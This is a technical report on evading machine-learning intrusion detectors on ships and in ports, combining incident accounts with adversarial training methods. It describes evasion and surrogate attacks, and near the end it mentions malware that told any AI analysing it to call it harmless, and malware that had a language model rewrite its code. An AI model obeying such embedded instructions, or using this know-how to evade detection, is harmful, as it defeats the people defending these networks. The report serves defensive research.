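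One experiment used projected gradient descent to make patches that caused the camera model to detect objects that weren't there. Adversarial training consisted of adding 197 such patches to the training data, about 10% of the total, and retraining the model. The table gives the mean squared error for this and other attacks. If a system is 50% confident in an object that doesn't exist, for instance, the squared error is 0.25.

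| Attack | No defence | Sensor fusion | Alternative defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the camera image | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199 (adversarial training) |
| Altered pixels in the radar and AIS displays | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195 (JPEG compression) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | 0.000 | Not tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | 0.514 | Not tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | 0.444 | Not tested |

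Adversarial training reduced the error by about 0.06. The model's average confidence in a nonexistent object fell from 0.50 to 0.43, still above its default threshold of 0.3 for reporting one. The results also became more variable, and accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly. This small benefit comes from one model and one modest set of patches, so it doesn't show how well a larger training effort would work.

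The patch attack altered only the camera image, and sensor fusion removed the resulting error entirely, probably because neither radar nor AIS showed an object in the same place. Fusion did worse than JPEG compression against altered pixels in the radar and AIS displays. Its error was zero with one false contact but remained high with three or five (0.444 with five), perhaps because some of the contacts appeared to confirm one another. Walter and colleagues, however, argue that extra contacts give the system more information to check. A fairer comparison with adversarial training would use an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence to make the camera, radar and AIS all show the same false ship.

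## How severe is a missed intrusion for cargo, navigation and ports?

An operator's losses from a missed intrusion depend on what the intruder does next and how long it takes anyone to notice. Tests of detectors count missed records and don't measure these losses. In the best-documented transport incidents, detection was late or failed, but public accounts don't describe an attacker deceiving a learned detector. These incidents show how much damage a missed attack can do, but not how often evasion causes one.

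### Stolen containers and false weights

A container terminal hands over a container to whoever arrives with the right reference or PIN code. Customs officers decide which containers to open partly from cargo records. An intruder who can read or change this data can therefore steal a container or make an inspection less likely. Belga News Agency's *Major ports and Europol focus on cooperation against organised crime* describes a joint report by Europol, the EU's police agency, and several large ports. EU seaports handle about 90 million containers a year, and the authorities can inspect only 2% to 10% of them. Europol and the ports add that fraud with PIN codes and container references is increasing.

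Drug traffickers exploited this weakness in Antwerp for about two years from 2011. ASIS's *Hackers Turn to Cargo Crime* (2014) describes the intrusion using a statement from the city's public prosecutor. The gang's hackers first sent deceptive emails to employees, but their targets noticed and installed firewalls. The hackers then got into the building and attached keystroke loggers, which record what people type, including their passwords. Once inside the system, they changed container data so that the cargo appeared to be ordinary goods such as bananas or timber. The traffickers then took the containers from the port.

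Police eventually seized about a ton of heroin and a ton of cocaine, according to SecurityWeek's *Drug Traffickers Hacked Shipping Systems to Track Large Drug Shipments*. Ship Technology puts the street value of the smuggled drugs at £130 million. The scheme came to light when staff noticed missing containers, not through a detector alarm.

The gang needed to stay hidden, because a port that knew about the intrusion could have changed its release codes and held suspicious containers. Earlier detection would probably have prevented some of the thefts, but it might not have ended the scheme, since the gang had already responded to one discovery by finding another way in. A network detector might have missed the keystroke loggers, but it would have had a better chance of noticing the activity that followed, such as an employee's account logging in at an odd hour or looking up containers unrelated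 to their work. A few such lookups a day can resemble normal activity, so the hackers could have avoided detection without altering any traffic.

Later smugglers needed intrusions only to read port records, which leaves no false entry for a detector to find. OCCRP's *Inside Job*, an investigation based partly on court records, describes a man in the Netherlands who hacked port systems in Rotterdam and Antwerp and sold the data to cocaine traffickers. He advised them on which containers would best hide drugs and helped them collect the goods. A bribed employee made one of the intrusions possible by inserting a USB stick with malware into a port computer.

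False cargo data could cause physical harm. A ship's loading computer uses the weight and position of each container to calculate whether the ship will be stable and whether the hull can bear the load. If an intruder made heavy containers appear light, the crew might load too much weight high up and leave the ship less stable than the computer shows.

Holt's *When the Hacker Comes Aboard* reports a case in which part of this path existed. CyberOwl, which monitors ships' networks, found remote-access malware on a container ship's business computers. Someone had also wrongly connected a cargo system to the same network. CyberOwl's chief executive, Russell Kempley, said there was no evidence that the attacker intended to reach the cargo system, and that several barriers still stood between the malware and any physical effect. Monitoring detected the malware, and its early removal closed the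 path before anyone used it.

Kempley estimates that malware giving an outsider remote access makes up over 60% of what CyberOwl finds. The first intruder often sells this access to someone else, who then steals data or demands a ransom. Detecting the malware before the buyer acts can prevent the worst damage, but an evasion attack could keep it hidden until then.

### How an office intrusion stops a port

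An intruder can stop a port's cranes without controlling them. In *Ports Under Siege* (King, 2025), the consultant Austin Reid explains that most attacks hit business computers first. The operator may then stop the cranes and other equipment, either as a precaution or because the equipment depends on the affected systems. Gates, schedules and inventories all rely on office networks, and without them a terminal can't keep an accurate account of its cargo. Even if the cranes still work, nobody can be sure which container to lift or where to put it.

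The most expensive example is NotPetya, which hit the Danish shipping company Maersk in June 2017. Western governments attributed it to Russian military intelligence, which had aimed it at Ukraine. The malware looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. King reports that it disabled nearly 50,000 laptops and paralysed 17 of Maersk's 76 ports within minutes. Staff had to check the contents of containers by hand. Maersk estimated its losses at $250 million to $300 million.

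Other incidents were shorter, but they also stopped or slowed the movement of containers:

| Incident | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Maersk, June 2017 | 17 ports and much of the company's office network | Weeks of disruption |
| Nagoya, July 2023 | Container operations at Japan's busiest container port | About two days |
| DP World Australia, November 2023 | Truck access to terminals in Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Fremantle | About three days |
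| North Carolina Ports, August 2026 | Normal gate openings and computerised cargo processing | Contained the next day |

The details of the Nagoya and North Carolina incidents come from a Newsweek report, *Cyber Attacks Bombard US Ports With 'Thousands' of Hacks* (Matthews, 2026). Cargo delays last longer than the outage itself, because containers keep arriving while a terminal is shut. At DP World, about 30,000 had piled up by the time the terminals reopened. Clearing such a backlog by hand is slow. After ransomware hit the South African port operator Transnet in 2021, workers processed about three containers an hour, according to King. At that rate, 1,000 containers would take about two weeks of work around the clock.

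At Maersk, an alarm would have been of little use once NotPetya began to spread, because people could not have responded within minutes. But the attackers had entered through tampered updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, which they had begun distributing weeks earlier. A detector that noticed the tampered program's unusual connections during those weeks could have prevented most of the loss.

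The Nagoya attackers used ransomware on the port's container-tracking system. Ransomware gangs usually need time to move through a network before they start encrypting files, so an alarm in that period might have prevented the port's two-day disruption. Nobody can say how likely this was without knowing how long the intruders had been in the network, and the same is true of Transnet. North Carolina Ports contained its attack within about a day, so an earlier alarm could have saved at most some hours of manual work.

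The DP World case shows that detecting an intrusion does not always prevent disruption. When the company noticed the intruders, it disconnected its Australian terminals from the internet. This probably limited the damage (the company later said that the hackers had stolen employee data but deployed no ransomware), but it also stopped the trucks. An earlier alarm would have helped if it had let the company isolate a few machines instead of a national network. A false alarm that led to the same response would have been extremely expensive, which gives a terminal operator a good reason to set the alarm threshold high.

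Attacks that damage equipment remain a concern but are harder to document. In 2024 the US Coast Guard confirmed that investigators had found vulnerabilities in the remote connections of Chinese-made cranes at American ports. Matthews notes that the investigators had not established that China used them for sabotage, and that access to a port's business network would not automatically give an intruder control of its cranes. In a case described by Sivesind (2026) in *U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Report*, ransomware encrypted hotel-management software on cruise ships, but steering and propulsion kept working because they were on a separate network.

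### False positions at sea

Navigation incidents need different treatment because many involve no intrusion. Someone can jam or imitate satellite signals without entering the ship's network, so only a detector that checks the signal or the reported position could raise an alarm.

If that detector misses a false position, the harm depends on whether the crew or autopilot acts on it. Suppose the reported position drifts to port by 0.1 nautical miles every ten minutes, as in the earlier example of a slow forgery. An autopilot following a planned track would steer to starboard to compensate. After 50 minutes, the chart would still show the ship on its track, but the ship itself would be half a nautical mile to starboard. This hardly matters in the open ocean, but near a reef it could put the ship aground unless the crew checks the chart against radar, water depth or the view from the bridge.

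Two accidents in 2025 show how hard it is to attribute such harm. The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah in the Red Sea on 10 May and stayed there for more than a month. Windward, a company that analyses ship movements, concluded that interference with satellite navigation had probably contributed, because the ship's AIS track jumped between impossible positions. The track is good evidence of interference in the area, but it doesn't show what the officers saw on the bridge or whether they trusted it. If they were relying on the satellite position, an earlier warning that it was unreliable could have changed the outcome, but a network intrusion alarm would not have helped.

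On 17 June the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided in the Gulf of Oman, south of the Strait of Hormuz, and caught fire. Rescuers evacuated 24 people from Adalynn. Satellite navigation interference was widespread in the area, and two days earlier ship-tracking data had placed Front Eagle on land in Iran. But the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates said preliminary information pointed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the vessels. Radar can show another ship without satellite positions, so false coordinates don't by themselves explain a collision, though they may have confused the crews or added to their workload. If the ministry was right, better detection of false signals is unlikely to have prevented the collision, especially as the crews probably already knew about the interference.

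Crews also tend to deal with the immediate danger before looking for its cause. In *Batten the Hatches*, Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who work on US Navy and Coast Guard ships about how they would respond to a false GPS position, a loss of propulsion in heavy traffic and a failure of electronic navigation in a busy channel at night. Participants fell back on ordinary seamanship to keep the ship safe. This makes the ship more resilient, but Von Brock and colleagues found that it can delay recognising and containing a cyberattack. Participants often thought of the threat as navigation systems failing, although the most severe risks they described involved corrupted data. Many of them are therefore less likely to be watching for an attack that keeps every screen working.

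The participants were a small group recruited mainly through professional contacts, and merchant crews may respond differently. Still, the finding suggests that a missed alarm may be less dangerous to the ship in the first few minutes than to the network over the following days.

### The tanker intrusions of August 2026

Hackers now appear to have reached control systems on a loaded tanker. In August 2026, US Coast Guard and FBI teams boarded two tankers bound for Texas after finding signs that intruders had entered their networks. *The VL Prosperity Breach* (Martin, 2026) identifies them as VL Prosperity, which was carrying about 2.3 million barrels of crude oil, and Kohaku, which carries liquefied petroleum gas. The teams boarded VL Prosperity on 21 August and Kohaku on 24 August.

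Much about the reported hacks of two US-bound oil tankers remains uncertain. Sources told ABC News that the first ship lost communications for more than 30 hours after hackers struck in the Strait of Gibraltar (*Coast Guard, FBI investigating after 2 oil tankers bound for US hit*, 2026). Greig attributes the 30-hour figure to Mehr, an Iranian government-backed news outlet (*Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by 'foreign cyber actors'*, 2026). Cluley repeats an allegation that the hackers also interfered with the fuel systems and engine speed (*US Coast Guard and FBI board oil tanker to investigate cyber attack*, 2026).

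gCaptain's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites unnamed US officials who said investigators had found evidence of temporary access to the propulsion system. The officials did not know how long the access had lasted or what the hackers could have controlled. Martin's article, published a few days later in October, said that claims about access to propulsion, navigation and cargo systems came only from Iranian state media, which is incomplete for propulsion. Entering such a system is serious, but it does not mean the hackers changed the ship's speed. The FBI and Coast Guard reported no operational disruption, danger to the crew or environmental damage.

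On Cluley's timeline, the boarding came about two weeks after the alleged breach. Earlier detection could have shortened the intruders' access, whether or not they meant to use it. The public accounts don't indicate whether VL Prosperity had an intrusion detector, so they aren't evidence that one failed. If the ship did lose communications for 30 hours, the outage itself was an obvious sign of trouble to the crew, even without a detector.

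Fear of further attacks also makes ordinary faults harder to interpret. gCaptain's *Another Tanker Suffers Failure as Crew Suspect Cyber Attack* (2026) reports that the crew of a gas tanker sailing from the United States to Europe suspected a cyberattack had caused a systems failure. The crew's suspicion warrants investigation but does not confirm an intrusion. By September, US agencies were tracking cyber threats against nearly 20 ships, according to the Bloomberg report.

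### Why the number of attempts says little about danger

In November 2026, the Financial Times reported a sharp rise in attacks on American ports and cargo ships. *Hackers hit America's biggest oil export port thousands of times a day* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the newspaper's interview with Kent Britton, chief executive of the Port of Corpus Christi in Texas, which exports about 2.3 million barrels of crude a day. Britton said hackers probe the port "hundreds if not thousands" of times daily. The Port of Los Angeles reported stopping 120 million attempts in August, nearly double its monthly average in 2023.

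The Los Angeles and Corpus Christi figures can't be compared. The Los Angeles total averages about 3.9 million attempts a day, hundreds or even thousands of times the number at Corpus Christi, but this doesn't make Los Angeles that much more dangerous. Its count includes automated attempts to enter networks, collect passwords and install malware. A single program trying a list of passwords can generate thousands of entries, while a careful intruder with one stolen password may generate none. The totals also depend on what each port's software records and how it groups related events.

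Counts of blocked attempts exclude missed attacks, so they would have shown little activity during the Antwerp traffickers' most successful months. Better detection can even make a port look worse by revealing attempts that its old software missed.

Counts of confirmed incidents are more useful, but they have problems too. The Coast Guard responded to 42 reported maritime incidents in 2025, up from 36 in 2024. If such incidents occurred independently at a steady rate, the annual total would typically change by about nine from one year to the next by chance, so an increase of six is weak evidence of a trend. The increase could also be due entirely to new US rules that made reporting compulsory for many operators in July 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, recommended in 2025 that the Coast Guard make sure its incident data was accurate, and GAO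 (2025) lists that recommendation as only partly addressed.

How often an attempt succeeds and how far it then gets matter more than how many probes are blocked. Murray (2026), in *High-tech boardings and old-school threats*, reports that Coast Guard teams testing maritime organisations got into an operator's system with a simple phishing attack 53% of the time. This figure comes from organisations that the teams worked with and may not represent the whole industry.

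*Cyberattacks on US ports and cargo ships surge* (The Express Tribune, 2026) quotes Britton's remark to the Financial Times that a defender has to be right every time and an attacker only once. This is fair for keeping intruders out but too pessimistic for detecting them once they are in, because an intruder may need to steal a password, search the network, reach an important server and then act. A detector with an independent 50% chance of noticing each of those four steps would miss the whole attack only about 6% of the time. Evasion threatens this advantage because a method that hides one step from a detector could also hide the others, so the chances may not be independent.

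### Do attackers actually evade learned detectors?

There appears to be no confirmed public case, in transport or elsewhere, of a criminal or state attacker computing adversarial examples to evade a learned intrusion detector. Cruder evasion of other learned systems is common. Spammers, for example, have long added harmless words to their messages to get past filters that learn from word frequencies.

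Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers usually don't need sophisticated methods. One of their case studies examined phishing pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector, which used machine learning to recognise imitations of well-known websites. The pages used simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. These are still evasion attacks, but the attackers needed only a rough idea of what the detector looked for.

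The maritime evidence fits this argument. *Did security gaps at Antwerp port enable drug smuggling operations?* (Munro, 2024) describes port hackers who often use simple, outdated methods, along with bribes and threats. In September 2026 the Coast Guard and FBI warned that state-backed attackers were exploiting Fortinet devices, including firewalls and remote-access gateways, on ships and in ports. Holt reports that credentials associated with 74,000 such devices had leaked. An intruder who logs in with a real password already looks partly legitimate to a detector.

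The most direct evidence comes from seven missions that Coast Guard teams carried out in 2025 against networks defended by AI security products. According to Murray, one properly configured product detected a simulated attack within 30 seconds. Sivesind adds that this product had learned the network's normal behaviour, whereas products left on their default settings detected none of the testers' malicious activity. Neither account gives the number of products in each group, and the missions were not a controlled comparison. But they show that an AI-based detector can sometimes miss an attacker who makes no effort to evade it.

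A simple calculation explains when the extra effort would make sense. Let p be the chance of being caught without evasion, q the chance with it, L what the attacker loses by being caught, and C the cost of preparing the evasion. The attacker gains if

(p − q) × L > C

If a well-configured detector would catch an attack 80% of the time and evasion would reduce this to 30%, the attacker should be willing to spend up to half of L on evasion. If a badly configured detector catches nothing, p is zero and evasion is worth nothing to the attacker. The incentive to evade therefore grows as operators run their detectors better, so the present lack of cases doesn't reliably indicate what well-defended ports will face.

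AI tools could also change the calculation by reducing C. In November 2026 the FBI warned that hackers were using a tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on many organisations at once. Matthews reports that the tool lets criminals with little technical expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and that some hackers gained privileged access to networks in less than three hours. The FBI has not linked the tool to the attacks on ports, and Matthews's account of the warning doesn't mention evasion of learned detectors.

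Two malware programs described in 2025 suggest that malware makers are starting to try AI-related ways of evading detection. The security company Check Point described one that contained instructions for any AI system analysing it to report that it was harmless. The trick failed in Check Point's tests. Google later described experimental malware that prompted a language model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would be less likely to recognise it. Neither program altered network traffic to mislead an intrusion detector.

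A capable AI model could probably write the software for a surrogate attack, which used to require a specialist. It can't supply traffic like the target's, which Debicha and colleagues' simulated attacker already had. An intruder who used the leaked Fortinet credentials to take control of a ship's firewall may be able to record the traffic passing through it and train a surrogate on that. If the operator has separated the control network from the firewall, recording control traffic would still require access beyond the firewall.

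For some attackers, however, cheaper attacks may make stealth less valuable. A criminal who uses AI to attack hundreds of companies loses little when one of them raises an alarm, because the software can move on to the next. That lowers L as well as C. An intruder who has spent months gaining access to one tanker or terminal has much more to lose. Smugglers like those in Antwerp, and state-backed groups that want to keep access for a future crisis, therefore have the strongest reasons to invest in evasion.

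Their success would also be the hardest to confirm, because the operator may delete the traffic as benign before anyone suspects an intrusion. Investigators who find the damage months later would need the original traffic and the detector version in use at the time to tell a deliberate evasion from an ordinary miss.

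## How does adversarial training work, and which forms suit intrusion detectors?

Ordinary training uses only recorded traffic. Adversarial training also repeatedly alters records to fool the detector as it learns, and trains the detector on those altered records. Most of the methods come from image recognition, and researchers have adapted some to office-type network traffic. In the maritime trial, Walter and colleagues retrained a camera model, not an intrusion detector.

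### A worst case inside an average

Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As before, x is a record, y its correct label, θ the detector's parameters and L the loss. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance all those that move no feature by more than ε. E is the average over the data. The inner maximization finds the most damaging allowed change to each record, and the outer minimization adjusts the detector so that these altered records cause little loss.

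The invented detector with three features gives the attack record a score of 0.9 and raises the alarm, so ordinary training has little left to correct. With a budget of 0.6, the inner step finds the version of the record that scores −0.18, and the outer step trains the detector on it.

For a neural network, the training loop runs like this:

1. Take a small batch of labelled records, often 64 or 128.
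2. Move each record to a random point within the budget.
3. Run projected gradient descent from that point. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps for handwritten digits and 7 for colour photographs.
4. Give the altered records their original labels and compute the detector's loss on them, either alone or together with the unaltered records.
5. Adjust the detector's parameters to lower that loss.
6. Discard the altered records and start again with the next batch, because the changed detector has new weak points.

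The parameter update treats the altered records as fixed, although any change to the detector also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies treating them as fixed if the function is smooth and the inner step finds the true maximum. Neural network training usually meets neither condition, but the loss still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

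If the loss were low for every change in S, the set of allowed changes to a record, none of those changes could fool the detector on that record. This guarantee doesn't cover changes outside S. It also depends on a strong inner attack, because the training loss can be low when the attack is too weak to find the worst change.

The detector also needs enough capacity. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, the networks ended up giving every input the same label, although networks of that size were accurate after ordinary training. This matters on ships, where a detector may have to run on modest hardware.

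### What training does to a linear detector

For logistic regression, the inner step has an exact answer. Label attacks y = +1 and benign records y = −1, and define the margin as

m = y(w · x + b)

where w · x is the weighted sum of the features and b is a constant. The margin is positive when the detector is right. A change δ adds y(w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …) to it. Each feature can move by at most ε, so the most that feature j can take off the margin is ε|wⱼ|, by moving the full distance in the harmful direction. The features move independently, so the worst total is

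ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

and needs no search for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues derived this result, although the formula printed in their paper misplaces y and is correct only for records labelled +1. In the invented detector, the weights add up to 1.8, so a budget of 0.6 takes 1.08 off the margin of 0.9. The loss on that record rises from 0.34 to 0.79, which gives training a reason to change the weights.

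Giving feature j a weight wⱼ helps the detector separate attacks from benign traffic, but it also lets the attacker shift the detector's score by up to ε|wⱼ|. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the weights of features that differ only slightly between the two classes, because the attacker can erase such a small difference.

If some features are easier to alter than others, each can have its own limit εⱼ, and the penalty becomes the sum of εⱼ|wⱼ|. Suppose again that the attacker can't change the first feature, the rate of a flood, without ruining the attack. Its limit is zero, so relying on it costs nothing. The table compares the original weights with a set chosen by hand to show the direction in which training would push them:

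| | Original weights (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) | Shifted weights (1.2, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a benign record (1.0, 1.0, 0.6) | −0.36 | −0.38 |
| Score of the attack record (2.0, 1.5, 1.0) | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Smallest ε that evades by changing the second and third features | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Both versions classify the unaltered records correctly, but the shifted weights more than double the change the attacker needs to make. A change of 2.1 would also take both features below zero, so if the features are counts of packets or bytes, the attacker can't evade the detector this way.

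Suppose the attacker instead has a fixed total amount of change, ε, to divide among the features. The attacker does best by changing only the feature with the largest weight, which reduces the margin by ε times that weight. Training then tends to spread the weights evenly. The budget the developer specifies therefore determines whether adversarial training concentrates a detector's weights on fewer features or spreads them out.

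Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training with L1 weight decay, which adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. Weight decay keeps penalizing the weights however well the model performs, while the penalty in adversarial training is inside the loss and fades once the margins are large enough. But if a model already fits the data poorly, adversarial training makes the fit worse.

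A linear detector's score changes at the same rate everywhere, so it can only balance one weight against another. A neural network can keep its output almost constant around each training record and change it between records, but this requires extra capacity.

### Single-step, multi-step, TRADES and ensemble training

The form of adversarial training that takes the least computation makes each adversarial example with one step of the fast gradient sign method. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on the original and altered records. One step can be enough when the allowed alterations are small, because the loss is then nearly linear and the step lands close to the alteration that raises it most.

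With larger budgets, single-step training can seem to work when it has failed. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain that a network can lower its training loss either by becoming resistant to altered inputs or by developing sharp bends in its loss around each training example, which make the gradient there point in an unhelpful direction. In the second case, the single-step attack produces only weak examples, and a better attack still succeeds. They compared the directions chosen by single-step and multi-step attacks on a large image classifier, using a score of 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The score averaged 0.13 for the ordinary model and 0.02 after single-step training.

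The failure can be sudden. *Fast is better than free* (2020) calls it catastrophic overfitting and recommends occasionally running a multi-step attack on a batch of training data and stopping training if accuracy drops sharply. Starting the training attack from a random point helps, but *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that it doesn't prevent the failure at larger perturbation budgets.

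Multi-step training, the loop described above, is safer than single-step training but slower. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, say adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training. Intrusion detectors are usually much smaller than image models, so the added time is short. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026), one pass through 65,865 records took 1.2 minutes for an ordinary network and 3.3 minutes for their method with ten-step attacks. With so little time to save, an operator has little reason to accept the risks of single-step training.

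Zhang and colleagues proposed another variant, TRADES, which lets the developer set the balance between accuracy and robustness. It minimises

E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

where f(x) is the model's output for the original record and x′ is any version within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary records. The second penalises any difference between the answers for a record and its altered version, and the weight 1/λ sets how much this matters. On a standard set of small colour photographs, raising the weight from 1 to 5 lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 87.0% to 81.7% and raised it on attacked pictures from 44.7% to 50.6%.

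The balance between accuracy and robustness matters because a detector that raises an alarm for every record is impossible to evade but useless. Lower accuracy on benign traffic means more false alarms. TRADES suits an operator who knows how many alarms the crew can handle. The developer can train detectors at several weights and choose the most robust one that stays within that limit.

The second TRADES term uses no labels, so it could be computed on unlabelled traffic recorded from a ship. But nearly all of that traffic is benign, so it would mainly train the detector to keep its output stable when benign records change slightly. That does little to stop an attacker from disguising an attack.

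Ensemble adversarial training is aimed at black-box attackers, who can't see inside the detector and so craft their examples on a surrogate model. Tramèr and colleagues added training examples made against other models, which they had trained beforehand and kept fixed. Because these examples come from different models, they resemble what a black-box attacker would send, and the detector can't weaken them by distorting its own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues also show that, under certain assumptions, robustness to the training attacks limits the error on a future black-box attack that isn't much stronger on average.

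This approach is also useful for random forests and other tree-based detectors, which lack the gradients that the usual loop needs. A developer can generate adversarial examples against neural networks and add them to the forest's training data. But if this is done only once, the examples won't cover the retrained forest's new weak points, so the developer should attack the retrained forest and repeat the process.

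Intrusion-detection papers sometimes use "ensemble adversarial training" to mean something different from the method of Tramèr and colleagues, who used several models to generate the attacks. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Haroon and Ali (2023) generated examples by using four attack methods against one neural network. They then trained a decision tree, a random forest, a nearest-neighbours model and a logistic regression on the examples and combined their predictions, so their "ensemble" is the group of defending models. Four methods aimed at one network may all exploit the same weakness, so this training gives less assurance against an attacker with a different surrogate.

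| Variant | Where it fits best |
|---|---|
| Single-step | Small budgets, or very frequent retraining, with regular multi-step checks |
| Multi-step | Neural-network classifiers with labelled attacks |
| TRADES | The same classifiers, when the operator has a firm limit on false alarms |
| Ensemble | Tree-based detectors, and defence against attackers who use surrogates |

### Adapting the training to network traffic

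All four variants assume that the set S describes what the attacker can do. The image version, in which every feature can move up or down by ε, describes network traffic poorly. Training on impossible records uses up the detector's capacity and can make it stop relying on useful features that no attacker could alter.

The simplest correction is a mask, a list of ones and zeros that multiplies each proposed change so that fixed features stay fixed. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) describes an attack called PANDA that works this way. It changes only the time between packets and leaves addresses, ports and packet lengths alone. A developer can put the same mask into the inner step of training.

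The developer also has to decide which records to alter. The standard loop alters benign records as well as attacks. It changes each benign record to look as much like an attack as possible, then trains the detector to accept it. This makes false alarms harder for an attacker to trigger, but may also train the detector to accept traffic that looks like an attack. An operator concerned mainly about missed attacks should alter only the attack records, then check how many extra false alarms this causes.

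Linked features, such as total bytes and average packet size, must also change together in the training examples. Debicha (2023), in *Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*, uses a projection that updates the dependent features whenever the attacker changes one of the others. In training, the same projection would follow each step of the inner attack.

Even then, converting the altered record into packets may undo the alteration. Bunzel and Siwakoti saved PANDA's altered traffic as a packet file and read it back. Much of the alteration was lost because the file format rounds times to whole microseconds and timestamps have to move forward, and the detector's scores went back almost to those of the original attack. Developers who train on features can use the same test to see which of their examples an attacker could send.

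A mask marks each feature as either free to change or fixed, so it can't represent changes that are possible but have a drawback for the attacker. For instance, an attacker can slow a flood, but the flood then does less damage. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) replaces the usual distance with a cost. The attacker can make any combination of changes whose total cost stays within a budget. Raising a feature can have a different cost from lowering it, and switching between categories, such as two protocols, also has a cost.

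For a linear detector, if feature j costs cⱼ per unit of change, a budget B can reduce the margin by at most

B × the largest value of |wⱼ|/cⱼ

because the attacker spends everything on the feature that gives the most reduction for its price. Suppose that slowing the flood costs 4 per unit in the invented example, and changing either of the other features costs 1. With the original weights, the best purchase is the second feature and evasion costs 1.5. With the shifted weights (1.2, 0.3, 0.2), it costs 3.5. Training against this budget pushes the weights towards the features that are expensive to alter, so that the attacker has no cheap option left.

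Kireev and colleagues' full attack searches through changes one feature at a time and can take seconds per example, which is too slow for training. Their training method instead uses a simpler set of changes that allows ordinary gradient steps. This set includes everything the attacker can afford, plus some combinations that aren't possible. A second version sets a separate budget for each record, equal to what the attacker would gain from it minus the profit the attacker wants to keep. For a port, this would mean training hardest on the intrusions worth most to a smuggler. The defender has to estimate these amounts, and the protection weakens if the attacker's costs are lower than expected.

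They also tried removing every feature the attacker could alter. In detecting automated Twitter accounts, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so adversarial training could add almost nothing. Accuracy fell by seven percentage points in payment fraud and by more than twelve in home loans. An operator should run the same comparison on its own traffic before paying for anything more elaborate. None of the three datasets contains network traffic, and the method treats the alterable features as independent, so a network version would have to enforce the links between them.

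*Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, September 2026) applies the idea to detectors that keep learning from live traffic, but drops much of what made it useful. Every change is assigned a cost of one, whatever the feature, so the total cost is only a count of changed features. Nwokoye and colleagues also acknowledge that linked features can contradict one another. The search moves a feature by 20% of its range and keeps the change only if that change alone fools the detector. In the invented example, lowering any single feature by 0.6 leaves the score at 0.42 or above, so this kind of search would keep none of these changes, even though lowering all three features evades the detector. Training on the examples it finds can't prepare a detector for attacks that combine several small changes.

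### Layer-wise regularisation, a method from 2026

Nasir and colleagues' method, LARAR, looks at what happens inside the network as well as at its answer. A neural network processes a record in layers, and each layer can enlarge or reduce the effect of an alteration. LARAR measures this with a vulnerability score for each layer:

V = average of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

where h(x) is the layer's output for the original record and h(x′) its output for the altered one. If a layer produces (3, 4) for the original and (3, 3) for the altered version, the difference has length 1, the original has length 5 and V is 0.2.

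The detector is a classifier with two hidden layers, trained on labelled attacks from UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of computer-network traffic. Each batch goes through a ten-step attack, and the budget grows from near zero to 0.3 over 20 passes through the data, so the network meets easy examples first. Training then minimises the sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
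| Classification | Wrong answers on original and altered records, counted equally | 1 |
| Auxiliary classifiers | Wrong answers from a small extra classifier attached to each hidden layer | 0.2 |
| Gradient alignment | Differences between the loss gradients at the original and altered records | 1.0 |
| Feature smoothing | Differences in the last hidden layer's output | 0.5 |
| Layer vulnerability | Each layer's V, multiplied by that layer's own adjustable weight | 0.3 |

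The adjustable weights are new. They start at 1, and training is supposed to increase the penalty on whichever layer is more vulnerable. But V is never negative, so the easiest way to reduce the total loss is to keep lowering the weights, and training drove them to about −19.3 and −19.1. With a negative weight, a larger V reduces the loss, so training encourages the vulnerability the term was meant to penalise. Nasir and colleagues mistakenly interpret the negative weights as stronger protection.

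The final weights mostly reflect how long training lasted, not how vulnerable the layers are. The optimiser, Adam, changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate (0.001) at each update if the gradient keeps the same sign. With about 1,030 batches in each of 20 passes, a weight that starts at 1 would end at about −19.6, close to both reported values.

Nasir and colleagues report a modest gain over an earlier form of adversarial training, and V fell in both layers. The other four terms may account for this. A simple fix would be to keep the layer weights positive and divide a fixed total among them in proportion to V, but the paper doesn't test this.

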